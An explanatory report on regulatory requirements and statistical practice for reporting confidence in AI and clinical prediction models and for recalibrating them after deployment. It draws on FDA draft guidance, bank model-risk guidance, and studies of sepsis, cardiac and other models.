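# Regulatory requirements for confidence reporting and post-deployment recalibration of AI

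## What do confidence reporting and recalibration mean?

Confidence reporting means disclosing how accurate an AI system has been in tests and how likely any single answer is to be right. Recalibration means adjusting the system's probabilities to match what happens where people use it, usually without rebuilding the whole model. The two are connected because a system's accuracy depends on where it is used. A model that predicts well in the hospital where its makers tested it can mislead doctors in a hospital with different patients, and a credit model fitted to one bank's borrowers can misjudge another bank's, even if nobody has changed the code.

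Most of the rules on confidence reporting and recalibration come from three regimes. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software that helps diagnose disease, under statutes that bind manufacturers. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers AI across many sectors and, as a regulation, applies directly in every member state. American bank supervisors issue guidance on the statistical models that banks use. The most recent is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which it issued in April with two other agencies to replace guidance from 2011.

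These texts differ in legal force. Authorities can enforce a law, while guidance sets out how an agency reads the law or what it regards as sound practice, and a firm can usually satisfy the law some other way. Draft guidance is weaker still, since the agency is taking comments and may change or drop it. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which covers AI devices throughout their life cycle, is a draft marked "Not for implementation". An FDA agenda lists it among the guidance the agency still has to finish, and Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported AI guidance among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. The bank guidance from the Federal Reserve and its partners is final, but the agencies write in it that it sets no enforceable standards and that supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing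 from it. In a footnote, they reserve the right to act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk (the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output). Their statement that banks generally consider recalibration once a model strays from expectations therefore describes a practice that the guidance does not require.

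### Two kinds of uncertainty

A rule on confidence can address either of two quantities that people conflate in everyday speech. One is performance uncertainty, or how far a measured accuracy figure may be from the true one. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely a woman's ovarian tumour is to be malignant. On data from 894 women, ADNEX scored 0.91 on a common accuracy measure, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.89 to 0.93. The interval came from resampling the same 894 women 1,000 times and recomputing the score each time, so it reflects only chance variation in which women entered the study. Even a narrow interval of this kind does not show how accurate the model would be at a clinic whose patients differ from those women.

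The other quantity is output confidence, the degree of certainty attached to a system's output in a single case. CRASH, a web tool for patients with traumatic brain injury, estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months for a hypothetical 54-year-old. That percentage applies to one person and does not show how often the tool has been right.

CRASH also prints an interval around the 59%, from 47.7% to 69.3%. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, explain that such an interval reflects how much the estimate would change if the developers had drawn a different sample of the same size from the same population. Like the interval around ADNEX's score, it assumes that the population stays the same. Every value in CRASH's interval is a high risk. If the interval ran from 8% to 89%, a doctor might reasonably doubt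 that the model was useful for that patient. Most tools print no interval, and researchers disagree about whether they should. Riley and colleagues want developers to quantify this uncertainty, but do not want doctors to present it to every patient by default.

A rule can easily secure one of these quantities without the other. For example, a regulator may obtain a careful confidence interval for a device's accuracy while the device displays only "suspicious" or "not suspicious". A chatbot may attach "90% sure" to an answer when nobody has measured how often such answers are right. Whether language models can report their confidence reliably is a separate question.

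### Ranking cases and getting the probabilities right

Accuracy also has two parts. The first, discrimination, is a model's ability to rank cases with the outcome above cases without it. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC, also called AUC). The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. ADNEX's 0.91 is an AUROC.

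A model is well calibrated when the probabilities it assigns match observed frequencies. If it assigns each patient in a group a 20% chance of having a disease, about 20 in 100 of them will have it.

A model can lose its calibration entirely and keep its discrimination, because discrimination depends only on the order of its estimates. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUROC, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) likewise describe a heart attack model whose outputs are twenty times too low, so a patient at 40% risk is told the risk is 2% and forgoes a preventive treatment that would have helped.

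Milder cases occur in practice. Among the 894 women, ADNEX ranked risk very well but set its probabilities too low, and doctors found 23% more cancers than the sum of its estimates implied. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, checked on 2 million patients. NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776 and QRISK2-2011 had 0.771, so a buyer who looked only at discrimination would have slightly preferred Framingham. But Framingham overestimated risk. If treatment started at 20% risk, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

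Statisticians check calibration at several levels of strictness. The loosest check compares the average prediction with the overall event rate. A stricter check also uses the calibration slope to test whether predictions are spread too widely. The target slope is 1, and a lower value means that high risks are overestimated and low risks underestimated. A still stricter check plots a curve of observed frequency against predicted probability across the whole range. A usable curve requires a lot of data. One suggested minimum is 200 patients with the event and 200 without, which many single hospitals would struggle to collect for an uncommon disease. The same article calls perfect calibration for every combination of patient characteristics utopian.

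### What changes when the population changes

Distribution shift is any difference between the data developers used to build or test a model and the data the model receives in use. Drift is distribution shift that develops over time. How a shift affects a model depends on which part of the relation between inputs and outcome stays fixed.

Under a prevalence shift, the disease becomes rarer or more common but looks the same in the people who have it. Under a shift in inputs, which statisticians call covariate shift, a hospital may see older patients, but a patient of a given age and medical history has the same risk as before. *Shift Happens* (2021) cautions that a classifier can still do worse after covariate shift alone, unless it had correctly captured the relation between inputs and outcome. Under concept shift, that relation itself changes. In one example collected by Swaminathan and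 colleagues, a calculator of prostate cancer risk underestimated risk in later groups of patients. Men with the same test results had become more likely to be diagnosed with serious cancer, perhaps because urologists had gone from taking six tissue samples to taking twelve and pathologists had changed how they graded tumours.

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves that prevalence shifts and input shifts damage different things. The argument turns on two terms. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test leaves alone. Analysts compute sensitivity among the sick only and specificity among the healthy only, so changing the ratio of sick to healthy alters neither. The AUROC is built from these two, and so it holds as well. Calibration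 does not hold, because the outcome has become rarer for any given set of findings. With a pure shift in inputs it is the other way round: a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated, while its AUROC can rise or fall with the mix of easy and hard cases.

Van Amsterdam expects diagnostic models to meet mostly prevalence shifts, since a disease causes its symptoms, and prognostic models to meet mostly input shifts, since age or cholesterol helps to cause a later heart attack. Across 1,170 validation studies of cardiovascular models, changes in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, which fits the theory. But only 16 of those studies concerned diagnostic models, and the data did not cover calibration, so they leave that half of the theory untested.

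### A worked example

Suppose a specialist clinic and a screening programme each use a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 people. In the clinic, 20% of patients have the disease, compared with 2% of people in the screening programme.

| Per 1,000 people | 20% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct positive results | 180 | 18 |
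| False positive results | 80 | 98 |
| Share of positives who have the disease | 180 of 260, or 69% | 18 of 116, or 16% |

A patient with a positive result wants to know the probability of being sick, which is the positive predictive value in the last row. It falls from 69% to 16%, although the test works as well as before, because there are now so many more healthy people that the tenth of them who wrongly test positive far outnumber the sick people who test positive.

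The arithmetic is easier in odds, meaning the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.25, and 50% is odds of 1. Bayes' rule then reads:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times as often a result occurs in sick people as in healthy people. For a positive result it is 90% divided by 10%, or 9. In the clinic, the starting odds are 0.25, and multiplying by 9 gives odds of 2.25, or a probability of 69%. In the screening programme, the starting odds are 2/98, about 0.0204, and multiplying by 9 gives odds of 0.184, or a probability of 16%.

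A model that outputs a probability has, in effect, already done this multiplication with the old prevalence inside it. To move the model, one divides the old prevalence odds out and multiplies the new ones in:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds ÷ old prevalence odds)

When prevalence falls from 20% to 2%, the correction multiplies each patient's odds by 0.0204 ÷ 0.25, or about 0.082. A displayed probability of 50% is odds of 1, which become 0.082, or a probability of about 7.5%. A displayed 95% becomes about 61%. The ranking of patients doesn't change, because everyone's odds shrink by the same factor.

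*Prediction of significant prostate cancer in biopsy-naïve men* applies this correction to a model moved from a group in which 45.6% of men had significant cancer to one in which 24.5% did. The correction lowers a predicted risk of 50% to about 28%. *Shift Happens* gives the general version for more than two possible diagnoses, which multiplies each diagnosis's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

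The formula needs an old prevalence and a new one, and either may be unavailable. The old prevalence is the share of positive cases in the training data, which may not match the share at any real hospital. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) notes that developers often over-represent a rare class in training to balance the data. If they trained on equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, the old prevalence is 50%, and a hospital cannot apply the correction properly unless the maker discloses that. A hospital can find the new prevalence by counting its own confirmed cases, or estimate it from the model's outputs alone. The second method takes less work but relies on the model's calibration, which is itself in doubt. In a simulation, *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) found that one such estimate became less accurate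 as the model's calibration worsened, though using it was still much more accurate than making no correction.

### When more than prevalence has changed

All of this assumes that only prevalence has changed. In the data the model uses, patients with the disease must look just like those with the disease at the old site, and likewise for patients without it. This assumption often fails because places with less disease also tend to have milder cases, which are easier to miss. Doctors call this the spectrum effect.

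*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) describes a hypothetical test for bacterial infection. The test's developers evaluate it on clear-cut hospital cases and unrelated controls, and report 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity. In a family practice where 10% of patients have the infection, a doctor correctly adjusts for that prevalence and expects 78% of positives to be real. But only 50% are real, because the test has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92% among ordinary patients.

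The error can also go in the other direction. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) analysed 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests. Compared with studies in the lowest quarter of prevalence, those in the highest quarter had 1.47 times the odds of a correct positive in a sick patient, but only 0.47 times the odds of a correct negative in a healthy one. Suppose, for illustration, that the 90%/90% test changed by those average amounts when it moved from the clinic to the screening programme. Its sensitivity would fall to about 86%, its specificity would rise to about 95%, and about 26% of its positive results would be correct, compared with the 16% that the simple correction predicts. Murad and colleagues allow that flawed reference tests, as well as milder disease, may contribute to the association, but either explanation undermines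 the assumption that a test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one setting to another.

Sometimes the correction even moves predictions in the wrong direction. The 2019 article by Van Calster and colleagues describes a model of coronary artery disease built on patients of whom 31% had the disease, then tested in Innsbruck, where 44% had it. The correction would have raised every prediction, multiplying the odds by about 1.75, even though the model was already overestimating risk in Innsbruck.

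### Repairs, from the lightest to the heaviest

The smallest fix is to change the threshold at which people act, without changing the model. Suppose the screening programme wants to refer patients whose true risk is 10% or more. Under the correction, a true risk of 10% in this programme corresponds to a displayed risk of 58%, so staff could refer patients at a displayed 58% or more and make the right decisions. The displayed risk would still be wrong, which matters wherever a rule concerns what doctors or patients learn from it.

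The next repair shifts the intercept. Many clinical models are logistic regressions, which add a fixed number, the intercept, to a weighted sum of the patient's characteristics to get the logarithm of the odds. Changing the intercept moves every patient's log odds by the same amount. The prevalence correction is a special case, a shift of about −2.5 in the worked example. If analysts have local outcome data, they can instead choose the shift that makes the average prediction match the local event rate, without assuming that only prevalence has changed.

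Refitting intercept and slope together, or logistic recalibration, goes a step further:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

Analysts estimate *a* and *b* from local data. A *b* below 1 pulls extreme predictions towards the middle, which is the usual remedy for a model that fitted the noise in its training data. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* explains that this adjustment also leaves the ranking of patients unchanged. Therefore, no choice of *a* and *b* will help a model that has begun to rank patients badly.

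Retraining re-estimates all the weights. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* applied three of these repairs to a model that predicts success in fertility treatment. A few of the model's weights show how much each repair changes.

| Part of the model | Original | New intercept | Intercept and slope | All weights refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
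| Second treatment cycle, compared with first | −0.239 | −0.239 | −0.178 | −0.226 |
| Sperm injection, compared with standard IVF | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| Male infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

Logistic recalibration shrank every weight to about three quarters of its size. Refitting removed the apparent benefit of sperm injection and turned male infertility from a disadvantage into a slight advantage, so the result is arguably a different model. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* sets the threshold a little further on, at adding new predictors, which it treats as close to developing a new model that would need its own external validation.

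More extensive updates also need more data, since there are more parameters to estimate. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, every regular updating strategy performed better than leaving the model unchanged. Strategies that refitted the weights never did better than simple recalibration, and they often needed substantially more data to do as well.

Even a simple recalibration can change performance figures that a regulator has already seen. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX, the ranking of the women stayed the same, but their predicted probabilities rose. More women crossed the 10% threshold for advanced surgery, which raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. A manufacturer that recalibrates a device but keeps the old threshold is therefore selling a device with different error rates from the one it tested.

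Statisticians disagree about how readily to recalibrate a model. Van Calster and colleagues advised in 2019 that analysts who find poor calibration should consider updating the model, and van Amsterdam thinks a model that infers a disease from its effects will probably need recalibration at every new site. Swaminathan and colleagues object to adjusting the numbers before anyone knows why they are off. In their example, a cancer model from Hospital A fits badly at Hospital B because the two grade tumours differently. If B is about to adopt A's grading, the original model will soon be accurate there, and recalibrating it to B's old data would make it wrong. They do not oppose recalibration once someone has investigated the cause, and a well-documented change in prevalence would count as a known cause, so the disagreement is narrower than their title suggests. Their practical objection, that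 small units have too few patients, is harder to answer. About 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive care unit, and many of these units have fewer than five beds. A unit that size would take a long time to see the 200 patients with sepsis and 200 without it needed for a proper calibration curve.

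## How much does performance change at a new site or in a new population?

The best-known example of a medical model performing worse than its maker reported is Epic's sepsis model. Epic, which supplies records software to hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. It scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Researchers at the university tested the model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019 and measured an AUROC of 0.63. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. The researchers' results, published in 2021, also showed that the model was poorly calibrated.

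Some of the gap arose because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, whereas the researchers used clinical criteria. One of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong given the definition it used. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) scored a later version of the model on the same 198,494 hospital encounters and got AUROCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. They also cite another evaluation in which the original model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when researchers counted only the scores it gave before treatment began. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so some of its apparent predictive accuracy probably came from doctors who already suspected sepsis.

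Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using a single regression formula, and hospitals can fit it to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it first. The original model ran silently in the background, so the study could compare both versions on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis. The original's AUROC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the four systems, so differing definitions cannot explain all of the variation in its performance. The new version did better at every site.

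| Version 2 of the Epic model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

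Michigan had to lower its alert threshold to 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer. The AUROCs exclude patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available (last row), because the model is unreliable without one in a patient's first hour. At Michigan, these patients made up almost a third of all cases. Every site had fine-tuned the model, so Wong and colleagues could not say how it would have performed without local fitting. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

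Dutta and colleagues trained version 2 of the model on about 250,000 encounters from their own nine-hospital system. It ranked patients well, with an AUROC of 0.89 on the sepsis definition it was trained to predict, but even with local training, a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. Read as probabilities, the scores were off by about 5 percentage points on average, in a population where only 2.9% of encounters involved sepsis. The researchers found no drift in ranking performance over five and a half months, but they did not check for drift in calibration.

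### Other models at other sites

The problem extends beyond Epic's sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled outside tests of five Epic tools and found that AUROCs were lower and varied much more than the company had reported.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) argues that performance normally varies between sites, and that no number of successful tests can guarantee a model will work at the next hospital. In tests of 104 cardiovascular models on new patients, the median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. This drop overstates how far the models themselves failed, because about a third of it occurred because the new patients, who came from clinical trials, were more alike than the original patients and so harder for any model to rank by risk.

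Calibration varied more. Another team tested a COVID-19 mortality model in 24 cohorts across 16 countries. Its average AUROC was a respectable 0.77, but only 65 patients died for every 100 deaths it predicted. For a new hospital, the 95% prediction interval was 23 to 189 deaths per 100 predicted. Without its own data, a hospital could not have known whether the model would overstate deaths fourfold or understate them by nearly half.

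The COVID-19 model's predictions were also too extreme, with a calibration slope that averaged 0.50. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports an even lower slope, 0.304, for a thyroid cancer model that kept an AUROC of nearly 0.90 at a new hospital. Slopes this low may partly reflect overfitting during training that became apparent only when the models were tested elsewhere.

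Other models have performed well at new sites. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Duke Health's sepsis model, Sepsis Watch, at Summa Health, a community health system. The test covered 205,005 encounters in four emergency departments, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*. The review *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* describes the model's performance across sites as strong and such results as uncommon. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* reports that one intensive-care model for predicting acute kidney injury kept an AUROC above 0.80 at later dates and in other places. Another, with 20 variables, transferred moderately well to five Chinese hospitals and improved when researchers refitted it there.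 These results mostly show how well the models rank patients by risk. The kidney-injury review also cites an earlier review, which found that studies of kidney-injury models seldom reported calibration.

### Drift at the same hospitals

A model's predictions can also become less accurate over time at the same site. EuroSCORE predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, and Van Calster and colleagues describe its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Patients had become older, which raised the predictions, while anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so a hospital that monitored only that figure would have missed the change, even as predicted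 risk went from about a third above the actual death rate to about 2.7 times the actual rate. Kidney-injury models built on 2003 data from US veterans' hospitals also increasingly overestimated risk up to 2012, whether they were simple regressions or neural networks, although their ranking of patients by risk stayed fairly stable.

In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026) studied 25,344 admissions to 34 Polish intensive care units from 2010 to 2020. They repeatedly fitted a model to the earlier years and tested it on the next period. The links between individual risk factors and death changed a good deal. For example, patients with high blood pressure were at first less likely than others to die and later more likely, probably because doctors went from recording the condition in 37.5% of admissions to 61.1%. The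 model still ranked patients by risk about as well as before, and its calibration slope stayed near 1, but it predicted too many deaths in the final period. Liberski and colleagues therefore recommend checking calibration regularly and updating the baseline risk where needed, rather than rebuilding the model.

Drift can be abrupt. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) note in *Emerging algorithmic bias* that early in the coronavirus pandemic, a sudden change in patients and their symptoms raised one sepsis model's alerts by 43%, and hospital staff temporarily switched the model off.

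### How much recalibration recovers

When a model's main error is predicting risk that is too high or too low overall, a simple recalibration can restore most of its lost performance. *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* tested the American Framingham hypertension score on 17,852 people in Norway's HUNT health survey. The score ranked people by risk about as well as new models built on the Norwegian data, but it overestimated their risk so much that acting on its higher predictions would have done more harm than good. After a simple recalibration, it was nearly as useful as the best of the new models. Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, reached a similar conclusion from 158 tests of the 104 cardiovascular models. Using the models unchanged on new patients carried a substantial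 risk of harm, but updating the intercept, the slope or the whole model greatly reduced that risk.

Davis and colleagues ran the longest trial of repeated recalibration. They trained three models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, using operations performed at US veterans' hospitals in 2013, then tracked the models' performance on 1.57 million more operations up to 2023. Without updates, all three became less well calibrated and less accurate. In a parallel run, software monitored calibration and, when it worsened, applied the mildest correction that helped. Over ten years, the software recalibrated the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

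That was enough to keep calibration steady in all three models. Accuracy, the share of patients a model classified correctly, recovered only in the readmission model, which still identified a smaller share of the patients who were readmitted than it had when new. The effects on subgroups were mixed. Updates returned the accuracy gap between men and women in the readmission model almost to its original size. In the pneumonia model, drift had narrowed the calibration gap between men and women, but updates widened it again by improving calibration more for men, who made up 91% of cases. An accuracy gap between Black and White patients had also opened in that model, and updating did not close it.

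How often a model needs recalibrating depends on how fast the event rate changes. *Dynamic Updating of Clinical Survival Prediction Models in a Rapidly Changing Environment* (2023) simulated an annual event rate that fell from 5% to 2% over five quarters. The calibration of an unchanged model worsened each quarter, and a single update gave good calibration at some points but not at others. Recalibrating every quarter worked best. When the rate rose instead, refitting the whole model every quarter worked best.

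The prevalence correction, which needs no individual outcomes from the new site, can under-correct. *Minding non-collapsibility of odds ratios when recalibrating risk prediction models* (2021) shows that this happens when the patients are the same as before and each one's odds have changed by a common factor. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a 5% risk and half have an 80% risk, for an average of 42.5%. Better treatment then halves everyone's odds. The true risks become 2.6% and 66.7%, and the average falls to 34.6%. The correction uses only the two averages, so it calculates that odds have fallen by 28%, not 50%. It lowers the average prediction to 38.9%, which is about half of the reduction needed. The error grows as predictions spread out, so it is largest for the models that rank patients best. The paper offers an approximate formula that also uses the variance of the predictions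 and removes much of the error.

### How many local outcomes it takes

Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a local test needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. How long that takes to collect depends on the hospital. MetroHealth recorded 1,850 usable sepsis cases in about 55 weeks, so it would collect 200 in about six weeks. The two smallest hospitals in the system that Dutta and colleagues studied had 102 cases between them in five and a half months. If those cases were split evenly, each hospital would need almost two years to reach 200, and by then the earliest cases might no longer resemble current patients.

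With fewer cases, recalibration can make a well-calibrated model worse. Suppose such a model predicts ten deaths in a small unit every three months. In roughly a quarter of those periods, there will be six or fewer deaths, or 14 or more, by chance alone. Staff who recalibrated after a period with six deaths would cut predicted risks by about 40%, even though the original predictions were well calibrated.

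Small hospitals might pool their data, though this brings back the differences between sites that recalibration is meant to remove. They could also choose which patients' records to collect instead of taking them as they come. *Predictive case control designs for modification learning* (2020) proposes using the model's predictions to choose the records, which may reduce the number a hospital needs.

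### When the response changes the outcome

More data will not help if treatment prompted by the model has changed the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and 30 of the 100 would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 20 of those 30 cases. The records now show ten bad outcomes among the 100 flagged patients, so the alerts appear to be right 10% of the time instead of 30%. If the hospital recalibrates the model to those records, it will assign similar patients a 10% risk. Doctors may then stop treating them, in which case 30 in every 100 would deteriorate instead of 10.

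Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured this effect in simulations. When alerts raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the model's apparent sensitivity was off by about 40% and the apparent share of correct alerts by about 65%, although the model had not changed. They propose adding the prevented cases back:

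true share of correct alerts = observed share + (prevented cases as a share of all patients ÷ share of patients flagged)

In the example, that is 10% + (2% ÷ 10%), or 30%. But nobody can count prevented cases directly. A hospital can estimate them from the effect of the treatment if it has records of every important difference between treated and untreated patients. It could instead withhold alerts for a random group of patients and track their outcomes, but this is hard to defend once doctors rely on the alerts.

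The distortion can also make a model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, and the patient showed signs of organ damage. An alert that prompts doctors to take those steps can therefore help a patient meet the definition, which makes the alert look correct. The researchers were partly reassured that sepsis rates did not change after version 2 arrived. But all four systems were already using version 1 alerts, so the earlier rates may be distorted in the same way.

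Lenders met a similar problem in 2020. US unemployment rose from under 4% in February to more than 14% in April, and a credit model trained on earlier recessions would have predicted a wave of missed payments. But Congress let borrowers with federally backed mortgages pause their payments, and lenders that granted such relief generally had to keep reporting accounts as current if they had been current before. Recorded delinquencies fell, so the old models were too pessimistic for that year. Recalibrating them to 2020 data, however, would have built in the assumption that mass unemployment hardly affects repayment, which was true only while the relief lasted. Banks publish far less about the calibration of their models than hospitals do, so it is harder to say how large the errors were.

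## What must makers of medical AI disclose about uncertainty?

No general US rule requires manufacturers to put a confidence interval on the label of a medical AI device or show clinicians a confidence level for each result. The binding labelling rules, Part 801 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, cover devices of every kind and do not mention AI. They require directions that let a layperson, or a licensed practitioner in the case of a prescription device, use the device safely and for its intended purpose. FDA suggests that makers of AI devices could meet this requirement by describing the model and its performance, but says there are other ways to comply.

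FDA can add binding requirements, called special controls, for a particular type of device. For instance, the labelling of software that helps radiologists assess suspected cancers must summarise the performance testing, including analyses by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment. Makers of other types of device may not have to do this.

Makers must also make some information available to the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them through the 510(k) procedure, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The maker must either write a public summary that explains the basis for that finding or promise to supply its safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks. The rules do not require a particular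 statistic in either case.

### FDA's draft recommendations

FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 is far more specific, but it was still a draft in October 2026. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on FDA's B-list, for documents the agency would publish if resources allowed. Taylor reported that finalising it is among the top priorities for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI. Even the final version will not be binding, but makers will have some reason to follow its recommendations, since FDA can ask for any further information it needs to evaluate a submission.

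The draft covers both the submission, which FDA's reviewers read, and the label, which users read. The two lists differ.

| Information | In the submission | On the label |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figures with confidence intervals | Yes | Yes |
| Results by patient group, site and equipment | Yes | Yes |
| How the maker calibrated the output, if it did | Yes | Not listed |
| A test of calibration | For some devices | Not listed |
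| Variation in the output when a measurement is repeated | Where feasible | Not listed |
| A confidence value with each result | Not listed | An explanation, if the device shows one |

The intervals matter most in FDA's own review. A maker sets a performance goal before the study and typically meets it only if the lower end of the 95% interval clears the goal. FDA generally does not accept a primary analysis based on the point estimate alone. An appendix to the draft gives the example of a fictitious device that screens for "Disease X" from a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Its makers test it on 25,000 patients in five health systems. The lower end of the interval must be at least 75% for sensitivity and at least 50% for positive predictive value. The device meets both goals, with a sensitivity of 84% (interval 82.9% to 85%) and a positive predictive value of 55.3% (interval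 54.1% to 56.4%).

The breakdown by site shows a positive predictive value of 51.4% at hospital B, which the pooled figure hides. If B flagged the same share of patients as the whole study, about 30%, its interval would run from roughly 49% to 54%, and the device would have missed the goal there. FDA also recommends that test data come from sites other than those where the maker developed the model, and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate.

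Results for individual patient groups can be much less informative than the overall results. Unless a maker claims something specific about a group, FDA does not expect the study to include enough of its members to support a firm conclusion. In the example, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients make up 0.3% of the sample, or 75 people. If 20% of them have the disease, as in the study overall, the reported sensitivity of 83.6% is based on about 15 patients, and its confidence interval would run from about 59% to 95%. FDA's example has only placeholders for the subgroup intervals, but FDA tells makers to report them. Without them, a reader could assume 83.6% is as reliable as the overall figure.

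An interval can also be too narrow, or be calculated around a biased estimate. Ten images from each of 100 patients give less information than one image from each of 1,000, so FDA wants makers to account for repeated observations. FDA also warns about devices that reject poor-quality images, because the rejected images may be the hard cases. Suppose a device rejects 10% of images and is right about 90% of the rest. If it would have been wrong about every rejected image, its accuracy across all images would be 81%. FDA recommends that makers report how many cases the device rejects and do this worst-case calculation.

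None of these precautions accounts for a change in prevalence. If the Disease X device were used in a population with 2% prevalence instead of the study's 20%, its positive predictive value would fall to about 9%, far below the interval on the label.

### Calibration and the uncertainty of a single result

The draft gives calibration much less attention than accuracy. Makers should explain "any calibration of the model output", but in the technical description of the software, which goes to FDA. Devices that support decisions about prognosis "may need" a calibration analysis, among other methods. A calibration plot is one of several options for testing a device that gives a continuous risk score. The examples of performance measures for the label include AUROC, sensitivity, specificity and predictive values, but no measure of calibration. A maker could therefore follow the labelling list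 closely and still leave a hospital unable to tell whether about 20% of patients with a displayed risk of 20% have the predicted outcome.

The FDA writes that information on the uncertainty of device outputs is important because it helps reviewers interpret them. The studies it mentions measure precision, or how much the output varies when someone repeats the measurement. In a repeatability study, the same operator uses the same device on the same patient again. In a reproducibility study, the operator or the device changes. Precision matters for an app that examines skin through a phone camera, since a small change in lighting may alter the result. But a badly calibrated model would do perfectly in a repeatability study if it gave the same wrong probability every time.

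FDA recommends that the public summary describe the "statistical confidence level of predictions", where applicable. FDA seems to mean uncertainty in the device's measured performance, although the phrase could also refer to confidence in individual outputs. Its completed example summary gives intervals around sensitivity and predictive values but no confidence value for individual patients.

The fictitious device shows the clinician one of three messages. The first reports that Disease X is present and advises further evaluation to establish a diagnosis. The second reports that the disease is unlikely and advises the clinician to use clinical judgement. The third is an error message for a recording that failed the quality checks. About 45% of patients who get the first message do not have the disease, and the message is the same whether a patient is just above the threshold or far above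 it.

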